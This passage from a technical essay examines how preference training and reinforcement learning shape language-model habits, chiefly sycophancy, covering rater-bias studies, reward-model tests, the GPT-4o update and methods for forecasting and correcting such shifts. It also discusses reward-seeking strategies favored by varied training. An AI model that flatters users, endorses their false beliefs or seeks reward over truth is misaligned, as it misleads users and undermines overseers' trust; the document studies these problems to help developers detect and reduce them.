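Under the ideal formula, a reward of 1 for correctness raises the log-odds of a right answer over a wrong one by 1/β, whether or not the prompt contains a suggestion. The right answer's lead therefore grows, while the push from a suggestion stays the same. The Llama-3.1 family roughly fits this, but in the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, later training strengthened the push. The extra effect of a professor's or the user's opinion, compared with a bare mention, grew from about one unit of log-odds to between two and four. A correctness reward can't cause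 this under the ideal formula, so either another part of training taught these models to give opinions more weight, or training departed from the ideal.

Language models start giving in to users during a conversation mostly after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models largely kept their correct answers, while every later version gave them up more often at every level of certainty. Preference training reduced giving in for Tülu 3, where the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave in most, but increased it for OLMo-2.

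In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models immediately before and after preference training. The table gives the change in each sycophancy score, in percentage points.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pressure | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
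| Protecting the user's self-image | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Scores rose in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was only +0.3. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. That seems right for these models, but the result doesn't rule out some influence from human preferences. None of the three recipes used reinforcement learning against a learned reward model at this stage, and much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training. The last test in the table counts emotional validation as sycophancy, so some of what it measures may be courtesy.

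The largest rise came later, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions grew by 11.7 points in a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. These checks would not obviously reward agreement about politics or philosophy, so the change may have spread from other prompts through shared parameters, as the copying of wrong hints did in the experiment by Soubki and colleagues.

### What raters reward

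Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a regression that correctly predicted which answer people had preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness helped too. The effects were small, with a single feature changing an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points.

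A small preference among raters can have a large effect on a trained model. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user 56% of the time, its reward is 0.24 higher. If 10% of answers agree with the user before training, that difference raises the share to 12% at β = 1 and to 55% at β = 0.1.

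Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether raters favor agreement when it is unwarranted. A language model graded answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (real users) | Community Alignment (five countries) |
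|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and part of the preference for agreement is a preference for agreement with true claims. Chatbot Arena users, however, strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts favor agreement more because they may believe the mistaken claim themselves. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

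Raters and reward models also sometimes prefer persuasive errors to correct answers. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that it rewards agreement itself, since the endorsements included arguments and these corrections didn't. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

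Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers reduced agreement with wrong answers and made the model less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But Claude 2 already repeated such mistakes and gave biased feedback at the start of its reinforcement learning, and both behaviors increased during training.

### Why a majority is not enough

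A reward model's attitude to agreement depends on comparisons between one agreeing and one correcting answer. The rater-bias statistic of Shapira and colleagues averages the raters' log-odds over all such pairs:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. By the covariance rule, weak pressure then increases agreement if B is positive and reduces it if B is negative. (If preferences don't fit the rule, Shapira and colleagues show that B can be positive while the learned reward favors correction.)

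B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because log-odds give lopsided comparisons great weight. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are ordinary, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are absurd, and raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons. The log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.6 for the absurd ones, so B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 = −0.09, which means the reward favors correction on average.

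This gives little protection in practice. The tilt can at most reduce the absurd answers' probability to zero, while the multiplier on the ordinary agreeing answers keeps growing as β shrinks. In this example, agreement falls only if β is above about 10, and stronger pressure makes it rise instead, a reversal also seen with the mostly bad jokes. If half of the answers agree initially, 57% agree at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1.

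### Scoring agreement and correction

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favor agreement. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user's stance and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first, and public reward models scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar for three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The accuracy-first answers averaged higher on most prompts, so these reward models don't favor agreement in general.

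The researchers then split the prompts by whether agreement had scored higher than the alternative, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The same reward model scored both sets of answers, so the experiment mainly shows that its scores for staged answers predict how sycophancy changes when it selects among another model's ordinary answers. That is still useful to a developer who wants a warning before training.

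Shapira and colleagues did not control for warmth or length, so the staged answers may have differed in these as well as in agreement. Companies often use much larger reward models than the ones tested. A few prompts contain no false belief to agree with, such as one that asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. Most importantly, the test predicts the direction of change under best-of-N, not its size in a full training run. A version trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting point, but one comparison can't show that the reward's bias toward agreement was the cause.

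The split between prompts may help explain Yang and colleagues' results. If preference training raises sycophancy on a third of prompts and lowers it on the rest, the average change can be close to zero.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

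OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more detailed and more cautious explanation. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

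The ideal formula shows how this could happen, because the exponent contains a weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 lower than a plain one, and user ratings score it 0.6 higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the flattering answer's combined reward is 0.3 lower than the plain one's. With equal weights, it is 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, flattery that starts in 20% of answers falls to about 1% with the 90/10 weights and rises to about 40% with equal weights, although each signal's scores are the same in both cases.

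These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published none that would test its explanation. It called the explanation an "early assessment". Neither account reports retraining the model without the user ratings, so the ratings, the other changes or their combination could be responsible. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

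The failure of OpenAI's checks is better documented. The company's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

### Newer models and their users

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer the newest. On 3,298 prompts designed to invite inappropriate agreement, the models' rates of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. A commercial assistant can therefore show almost no sycophancy on such a test. Companies don't disclose enough about their training to explain why the models differ.

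Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the sycophancy rate for every model, by an average of 7 points. The rate rose 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of prompts from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. The profiles change the prompt and not the model, so a developer who tests without them may underestimate the sycophancy that users encounter. But the users were synthetic, and the percentages don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in real conversations.

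Whether users prefer sycophantic models depends on how preference is measured. Users seemed to like the GPT-4o update in its brief trial, and Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement on some subjects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that preferred answers in four preference datasets were slightly more often socially sycophantic. Another 2026 study, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that talking with sycophantic models made people less inclined to help others and more dependent on the model, effects that a vote cast right after an answer can't capture.

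### Whether flattery is a side effect

Flattery may not be a side effect like longer answers, because people like it and the reward can favor it directly. The covariance rule predicts the change either way, but repairing the reward helps only if the problem is in the reward.

Reward models may also come to favor agreement as they came to favor length. Users are often right, so answers that agree with them are often correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even reasonable preferences for such answers may teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. A reward model that can't check the user's claim might then favor agreement itself.

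A developer can test this for flattery with the rewriting method of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who added lines such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Their reward models favored such lines no more than people did.

Agreement with a false belief is harder to isolate, because removing the agreement also corrects the answer. The developer can instead score the same right and wrong answers with and without the user's stated belief in the prompt. If including the belief raises the wrong answer's score relative to the right one's, the reward favors agreement. If the wrong answer scores too high in both cases, the reward model has failed to detect the error.

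If neither test finds a direct reward for flattery but flattery still grows, the next step is to check whether the reference policy's flattering answers to a prompt score higher than its other answers to that prompt. They may score higher because they are better in some other way, such as being more thorough. If they don't score higher, the likely causes are drift or spillover from other prompts.

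The most direct evidence comes from training runs that differ only in their reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded it anyway, including those for social harmony, which favored avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a judge that favored the value and another with a judge that favored its opposite.

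After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the copies trained toward the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of prompts, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained toward the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. The effect is small, even though the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. Rewarding a pleasant quality therefore doesn't always produce sycophancy, so developers have to check what each set of instructions rewards.

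## Predicting which inherited conventions survive training

A developer can estimate a convention's frequency under the ideal posterior before training begins, because the covariance rule uses only the reference policy and the reward. The finished model may not match the estimate, since real training runs depart from the ideal.

### A forecast from weighted samples

The forecast takes five steps:

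1. Write a rule that scores the convention, such as 1 for an answer with a hedge and 0 for an answer without one.
2. Sample many answers to each prompt from the reference policy, using the prompts and sampling settings of the planned run.
3. Score each answer with the reward that training will use, including any penalties, and give it the weight w = exp(r/β).
4. For each prompt, add up the weights of the answers that contain the convention and divide by the total weight of all answers.
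5. Compare this weighted frequency with the plain frequency, then average the changes over prompts.

Suppose 30 of 100 answers to a prompt contain a hedge. Their average weight is 2, and the average weight of the other 70 is 3. The hedged answers then have a total weight of 60 and the others 210, so the weighted frequency of hedging is 60/270. Hedging should therefore fall from 30% to about 22%.

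A hundred answers can be enough for such a case. The starting frequency of 30% has a standard error of 4.6 points, but both frequencies come from the same answers, so much of the sampling error cancels in their difference. If weights didn't vary within either group, the forecast fall of 7.8 points would have a standard error of 0.8 points. Real weights vary, which makes the error larger.

Forecasts for rare conventions need an accurate scoring rule. Suppose 1% of answers contain a certain phrase, and the rule flags all of them but also 2% of the rest. About two-thirds of the flagged answers then lack the phrase. If answers with the phrase really have three times the average weight of those without it, the forecast will show its odds rising by a factor of only 1.7 instead of 3.

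The prompts also need to resemble real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. For similar reasons, a convention may appear more or less often on artificial prompts than with users.

### When a few answers carry all the weight

As β shrinks, a few high-reward answers account for more and more of the total weight. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*:

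(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of answers if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single answer has all the weight. In the arithmetic example, 40 of 100 answers are correct and have a weight of 9, which gives an effective sample size of 53. With a much smaller β it falls to 40 and stays there, because the wrong answers have almost no weight and the correct ones are weighted equally. Strong pressure is therefore manageable with a pass/fail check. The forecast becomes the convention's frequency among passing answers, and the developer needs enough passing answers to measure that frequency.

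Learned reward models are harder, because one answer usually scores higher than all the others. Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis proved in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2018) that this kind of estimate needs roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampling distribution. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the divergence of the ideal posterior is σ²/(2β²).

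| σ/β | KL divergence | Answers needed per prompt, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The estimate starts to work at these numbers of answers, but a precise estimate needs more. For a pass/fail check with pass rate A, the divergence is at most log(1/A), so the required number is at most about 1/A, which is about how many answers one must draw to see a single pass.

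The effective sample size can also be misleading, because it only reflects the answers in the sample. If one answer in a thousand passes, a sample of 100 contains no passing answer about 90% of the time. All the weights are then equal, the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, and the forecast is that nothing will change. Before trusting such a forecast, a developer should check whether the sample contains any high-reward answers.

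### Best-of-N as a cheaper test

Best-of-N avoids the worst of this problem. Shapira and colleagues prove that it has a covariance rule of its own:

change in the average of g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is again the proportion of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. No answer's weight can exceed N, so one lucky draw can't dominate a large sample. The rule also doesn't involve β, which helps if the developer hasn't chosen one yet.

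The developer can reuse one pool of answers per prompt instead of drawing N new answers for every trial. In a pool of n answers without ties, the answer ranked kth from the bottom is the best of N random picks with probability C(k−1, N−1)/C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A pool of 200 answers per prompt gives usable forecasts for every N from 2 to about 50.

Best-of-N changes inherited conventions little, mainly because it applies moderate pressure. Without ties, its divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for N = 64. This matches a σ/β of about 2.5 in the table above. Matching the row with σ/β = 5 would require N ≈ 730,000.

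Best-of-N can also move a convention in the opposite direction from the tilt. In the earlier joke example, best-of-4 makes jokes much rarer, while a strong tilt puts one in nearly every answer. Trying several values of N makes such a reversal easier to notice. Shapira and colleagues used the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers to predict what best-of-N would do, so their sycophancy test doesn't show how well best-of-N forecasts training. Neither best-of-N nor the weighted forecast can account for effects of the training algorithm itself, such as the extra length from GRPO's averaging.

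### What other tests can detect

A developer who doesn't yet have a reward model can audit the preference data by counting how often a convention appears in the winning and losing answers. This can suggest the direction of the change but can badly underestimate its size, which depends on what the reward model learned. In the data that Zhou and colleagues examined, expressions of doubt were only slightly more common in losing texts than in winning ones. If no comparison had such an expression on both sides, the text expressing doubt won about 47% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, that is a reward difference of 0.12, which at β = 1 would divide the odds of a hedge by 1.12. The reward model's scores on capital cities imply a factor of about 360.

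The rewriting test that Bharadwaj and colleagues used measures only how much a feature directly changes the reward. If adding the feature raises the reward by δ, the feature's odds rise by a factor of exp(δ/β) among answers that are otherwise the same. The test would miss the rise of "we" in the textbook example, which comes entirely from correlation. Using it alongside the weighted forecast helps separate direct effects from correlation.

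Both tests require the developer to name the convention in advance. Using features inside the network avoids this, since Soubki and colleagues could compute correlations with correctness for all 32,768 features of their sparse autoencoder. But with so many features, some will correlate with reward by chance. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the largest correlation among that many unrelated features would be around 0.13, so it is safer to select features on one sample and forecast their changes on another.

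A feature may also stop measuring the same thing as training changes the network, so one may have to refit the measure at every checkpoint. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by training only later layers, but a developer training the whole model can't do that.

### Expected fates

For a given prompt, a convention's fate depends mostly on why it is related to reward, if it is.

| Relation to reward | Example | Forecast as β shrinks |
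|---|---|---|
| Independent | British spelling in sums | Keeps its frequency |
| Correlated through quality | "We" in textbook-style answers | Moves to its frequency among the best answers |
| Paid for directly | Lists, if the reward model likes lists | Approaches 100% |
| Penalized directly | "I'm not sure", if the reward model dislikes doubt | Approaches 0% |
| Too rare to be selected yet | A phrase in one answer in a million | Unknown |

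Whether a convention is rewarded directly or only correlates with what is rewarded matters most under strong pressure. In the textbook example, a reward for correctness alone can raise the frequency of "we" from 26% to at most 42%, its frequency among correct answers. If the reward also includes a small bonus for "we", the frequency approaches 100% as β shrinks. At moderate pressure, forecasts for the two cases might be too similar to tell apart.

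When the KL penalty coefficient β is small, a barely noticeable difference in reward can greatly change how often the model follows a convention. A developer who plans to use a weak penalty therefore has to measure rewards very precisely before treating a convention as independent of reward.

For very rare conventions, a real run can end up far from the ideal posterior. If a one-in-a-million phrase earns an extra reward of 1, the ideal posterior at β = 0.05 includes it in 99.8% of answers. But the hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues sampled 12,800 answers (100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers per question). A run of that size would have about a 1% chance of producing the phrase even once, and training can't reward a phrase that never appears.

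*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies a less extreme case in a game where an agent has to open a chest. A key usually works, but if it fails, the agent may do better to switch to something else. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose each option about as often as their training corpus would suggest. Models with enough exposure were off by less than two percentage points on average.

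Wherever the agent's prior and the evidence conflicted, training moved its decisions toward the better choice, in all six combinations of objective and group size. This happened even though the key usually works, so most rewarded games are ones in which the agent used it, which could have strengthened that habit and made the agent slower to switch. On held-out problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy. When successful switches were rare, though, training strengthened the old habit, and the agent ended up worse than it had been without reinforcement learning.

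Counting how often the agent uses the key across all rewarded games gives the wrong direction of change. A forecaster should instead look at situations where the key has already failed, and compare the reward from switching with the reward from trying the key again. In a conversation, this means treating everything written so far as part of the prompt. For example, to forecast whether an assistant will keep apologizing after a user complains, one should sample replies to complaints.

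### Why forecasts from the starting point fail

The weighted forecast accounts for how covariances change under the ideal tilt, unlike a forecast that uses only the starting covariance. Neither forecast accounts for a training run that departs from the ideal path.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether a judge's leaning, such as one between elephants and tigers, can pass to another model through the scores the judge gives to unrelated text, such as numbers. The paper used the starting policy to calculate how readily each leaning should pass on. In one setting with 48 combinations of judge and trait, the sign of the calculated value predicted the direction of transfer on average. Average transfer was +0.0109 for the 29 combinations with a positive value and −0.0134 for the other 19.

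The comparison across nine settings was much less successful. None of six quantities measured at the start reliably ranked the settings by how much transfer occurred, and the correlations ranged from −0.19 to +0.27. In one setting, the reward shifted the student's numbers from an average of 9.5 to between 3 and 6. The relation that carried the trait was fixed, but its sign was negative for those smaller numbers. Predicting this at the start would have required many samples of small numbers.

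Details of the reward also affect how soon a forecast becomes outdated. In another setting, summing the judge's scores over tokens shortened the student's answers to 29.5 characters and brought its KL divergence to 0.91 by step 80. Averaging the scores per token left answers at 79.2 characters and the divergence at 0.14.

Spillover between prompts causes a different error. Huang and colleagues derive an equation for the change in an answer's probability in one update, which in simplified form is

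Δπ(i) ≈ η · π(i) · Σⱼ π(j) · Kᵢⱼ · A(j)

Here η is the learning rate and A(j) is the advantage of answer j, which may be an answer to a different prompt. Kᵢⱼ measures how much strengthening answer j also strengthens answer i. Biologists use equations of this form, called replicator equations, to model competing types in a population.

Huang and colleagues conclude that training can lower the probability of a correct but less general way of answering, so that one that works on more prompts replaces it. The ideal tilt can't do this, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor. A weighted forecast may therefore overestimate how well conventions that suit only a few kinds of question survive training.

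Knowing which habits tend to change together could help correct the forecast, but people aren't yet good at predicting this. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, describes a contest based on 24 behavioral tendencies. The organizers fine-tuned models to have more or less of each tendency and measured how all 24 changed. Entrants either predicted the results directly or wrote a theory that a language model turned into predictions.

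Each entry's score was the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured changes, and the highest possible score was 0.85. The best outside entry, Quine, scored 0.36 if the cases it left blank are ignored and 0.28 if blanks count as predictions of no change. Under the second rule, a theory based on human psychology came first with 0.30. These entries all beat chance but leave most of the pattern unexplained. The contest used supervised fine-tuning, and spillover may differ in reinforcement learning.

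A developer can make up for some of this by repeating the forecast during training. If the current policy is π, one samples answers from it and gives each the weight

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)

The weighted frequency again estimates the convention's frequency under the ideal posterior. As the run approaches that posterior, the weights become more equal, so the estimate needs fewer samples. But a convention that has already disappeared from the current model won't appear in these samples, so the developer should keep the original samples for comparison.

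OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment across training steps and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify a run. Tracking detects changes after they begin, including behavior that was too rare to appear in any forecast. The same method would work for hedging or thanking users, and it would take little extra effort because training already produces the answers.

### Varied training and general habits

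*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it in several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

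A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. It compares reward-seeking reasoning with behavior that earns high reward without considering it. Varied enough training lets reward-seeking dominate, even if it starts out very improbable. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is almost a straight line on a log-log plot.

The equation for reward-only gradient ascent shows where such a line could come from. Suppose there are M environments, and in each of them a general strategy and a local one earn the same reward. All environments share one parameter for the general strategy, while each has its own parameter for the local one. If the shares are the same everywhere, the log ratio of general to local answers changes in proportion to

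M · p(general) − p(local)

With M environments, the general strategy gains if its share is more than 1/M of the local strategy's share. If the general strategy starts in 0.1% of answers and the local strategy in 10%, the general strategy needs more than 100 environments to gain. If it starts in 0.01%, it needs more than 1,000, so the threshold plotted against its starting share is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Spreading a fixed amount of training over more environments slows both strategies equally and doesn't move the threshold. The ideal posterior would keep the original ratio for any number of environments, since the two strategies earn the same reward.

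The same reasoning may apply to conventions. A firm tone can appear in almost any answer, while the phrase "we now divide both sides by two" is useful only in mathematics. If both are equally common among good answers where they fit, training on varied tasks should strengthen the firm tone more. This prediction is an extrapolation from a model with one parameter per strategy, and large networks share parameters in more complicated ways.

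Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related argument that widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced in more circumstances, and suggests that reasoning a model never uses during training might atrophy. If that also holds for conventions, a model trained only on mathematics and code could lose its way of offering condolences, even though training never penalized it. The ideal formula predicts no change on prompts that call for condolences.

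Some of these patterns are invisible in the sampled text. An assistant might correct a user because the correction is true or because it expects a grader to check, and the two motives can produce the same answers throughout training. When they do, weighting the samples can't separate them. Redwood Research has proposed a "behavioral selection model" for such cases, which uses a causal graph to trace how a pattern of thought leads to its own reinforcement. The model combines this with a prior over patterns, and Redwood compares the result to Bayesian updating. Such a forecast depends on judgment about the prior, because motives can't be counted in a sample the way hedges can.

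### Protecting a convention

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They subtract an amount λ from the reward of each answer that agrees with a false belief. With the KL coefficient written as β, the formula is

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers to the prompt and m₀ the average weight of the others. Subtracting λ divides the weight of every agreeing answer by m₁/m₀, so the two averages become equal and the odds of agreement stay where they were. Of all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the result is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected ideal posterior.

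If training would make a convention rarer, the same calculation gives the bonus that keeps its frequency constant, which is β · log(m₀/m₁). In the arithmetic example with β = 0.455, hedged answers have an average weight of 3 and plain ones 5, so the bonus is 0.23.

| | Reference policy | Tilt without bonus | Tilt with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 40% | 85.7% | 84.0% |
| Answers with a hedge | 40% | 28.6% | 40% |
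| Correct answers with a hedge | 25% | 25% | 35.7% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |

The bonus lowers accuracy only slightly, but it may preserve the overall frequency of hedging rather than its link to doubtful answers. Without the bonus, the model hedged less because it gave fewer wrong answers. The bonus restores the frequency by adding hedges to correct answers, so a developer who wants hedges to mark doubtful answers would do better not to use it. Preserving the overall frequency makes more sense for a convention such as thanking the user, which isn't meant to indicate whether an answer is correct.

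The right bonus also depends on β. If the developer keeps the bonus at 0.23 but lowers β to 0.1, hedging rises to 77%. The right bonus at that β is only 0.07.

Calculating λ for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and Shapira and colleagues warn that the values may not generalize to new prompts. They therefore also derive a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief, which holds sycophancy constant only on average. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time on each of two such prompts. On the first, agreeing answers have four times the average weight of the others, and on the second the weights are equal. With a single λ that keeps the average at 20%, agreement rises to about 30% on the first prompt and falls to about 10% on the second.

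Shapira and colleagues didn't test their correction in training. They cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Detecting agreement reliably is harder than subtracting it, because users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral reply can look like a soft endorsement. A model under optimization may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

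Changing the data avoids the need for a detector during reinforcement learning. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts is right, having other people rate the answers should weaken the link between agreement and reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples to break such links, which clearly helped with two of their five features. If the reward is already accurate and the convention is simply more or less common in good answers than in bad ones, the developer has to change the reference policy instead.

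The most direct option is to reward the desired behavior itself. In 2026, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations in health, science, education and other fields, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. The models did better than a baseline with the same amount of compute on over 80% of more than 50 independent tests of alignment and beneficial behavior. Spillover between prompts helped here, because the traits carried over to situations outside the training set.

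Broad traits such as truthfulness are probably easier to reward safely than particular phrases. Rewarding every hedge pushes the share of answers that contain one toward 100% as β shrinks, and a hedge in every answer gives the reader no information. A reward for truthfulness can favor hedging where the model is likely to be wrong and penalize it elsewhere, if the judge can distinguish the two cases.
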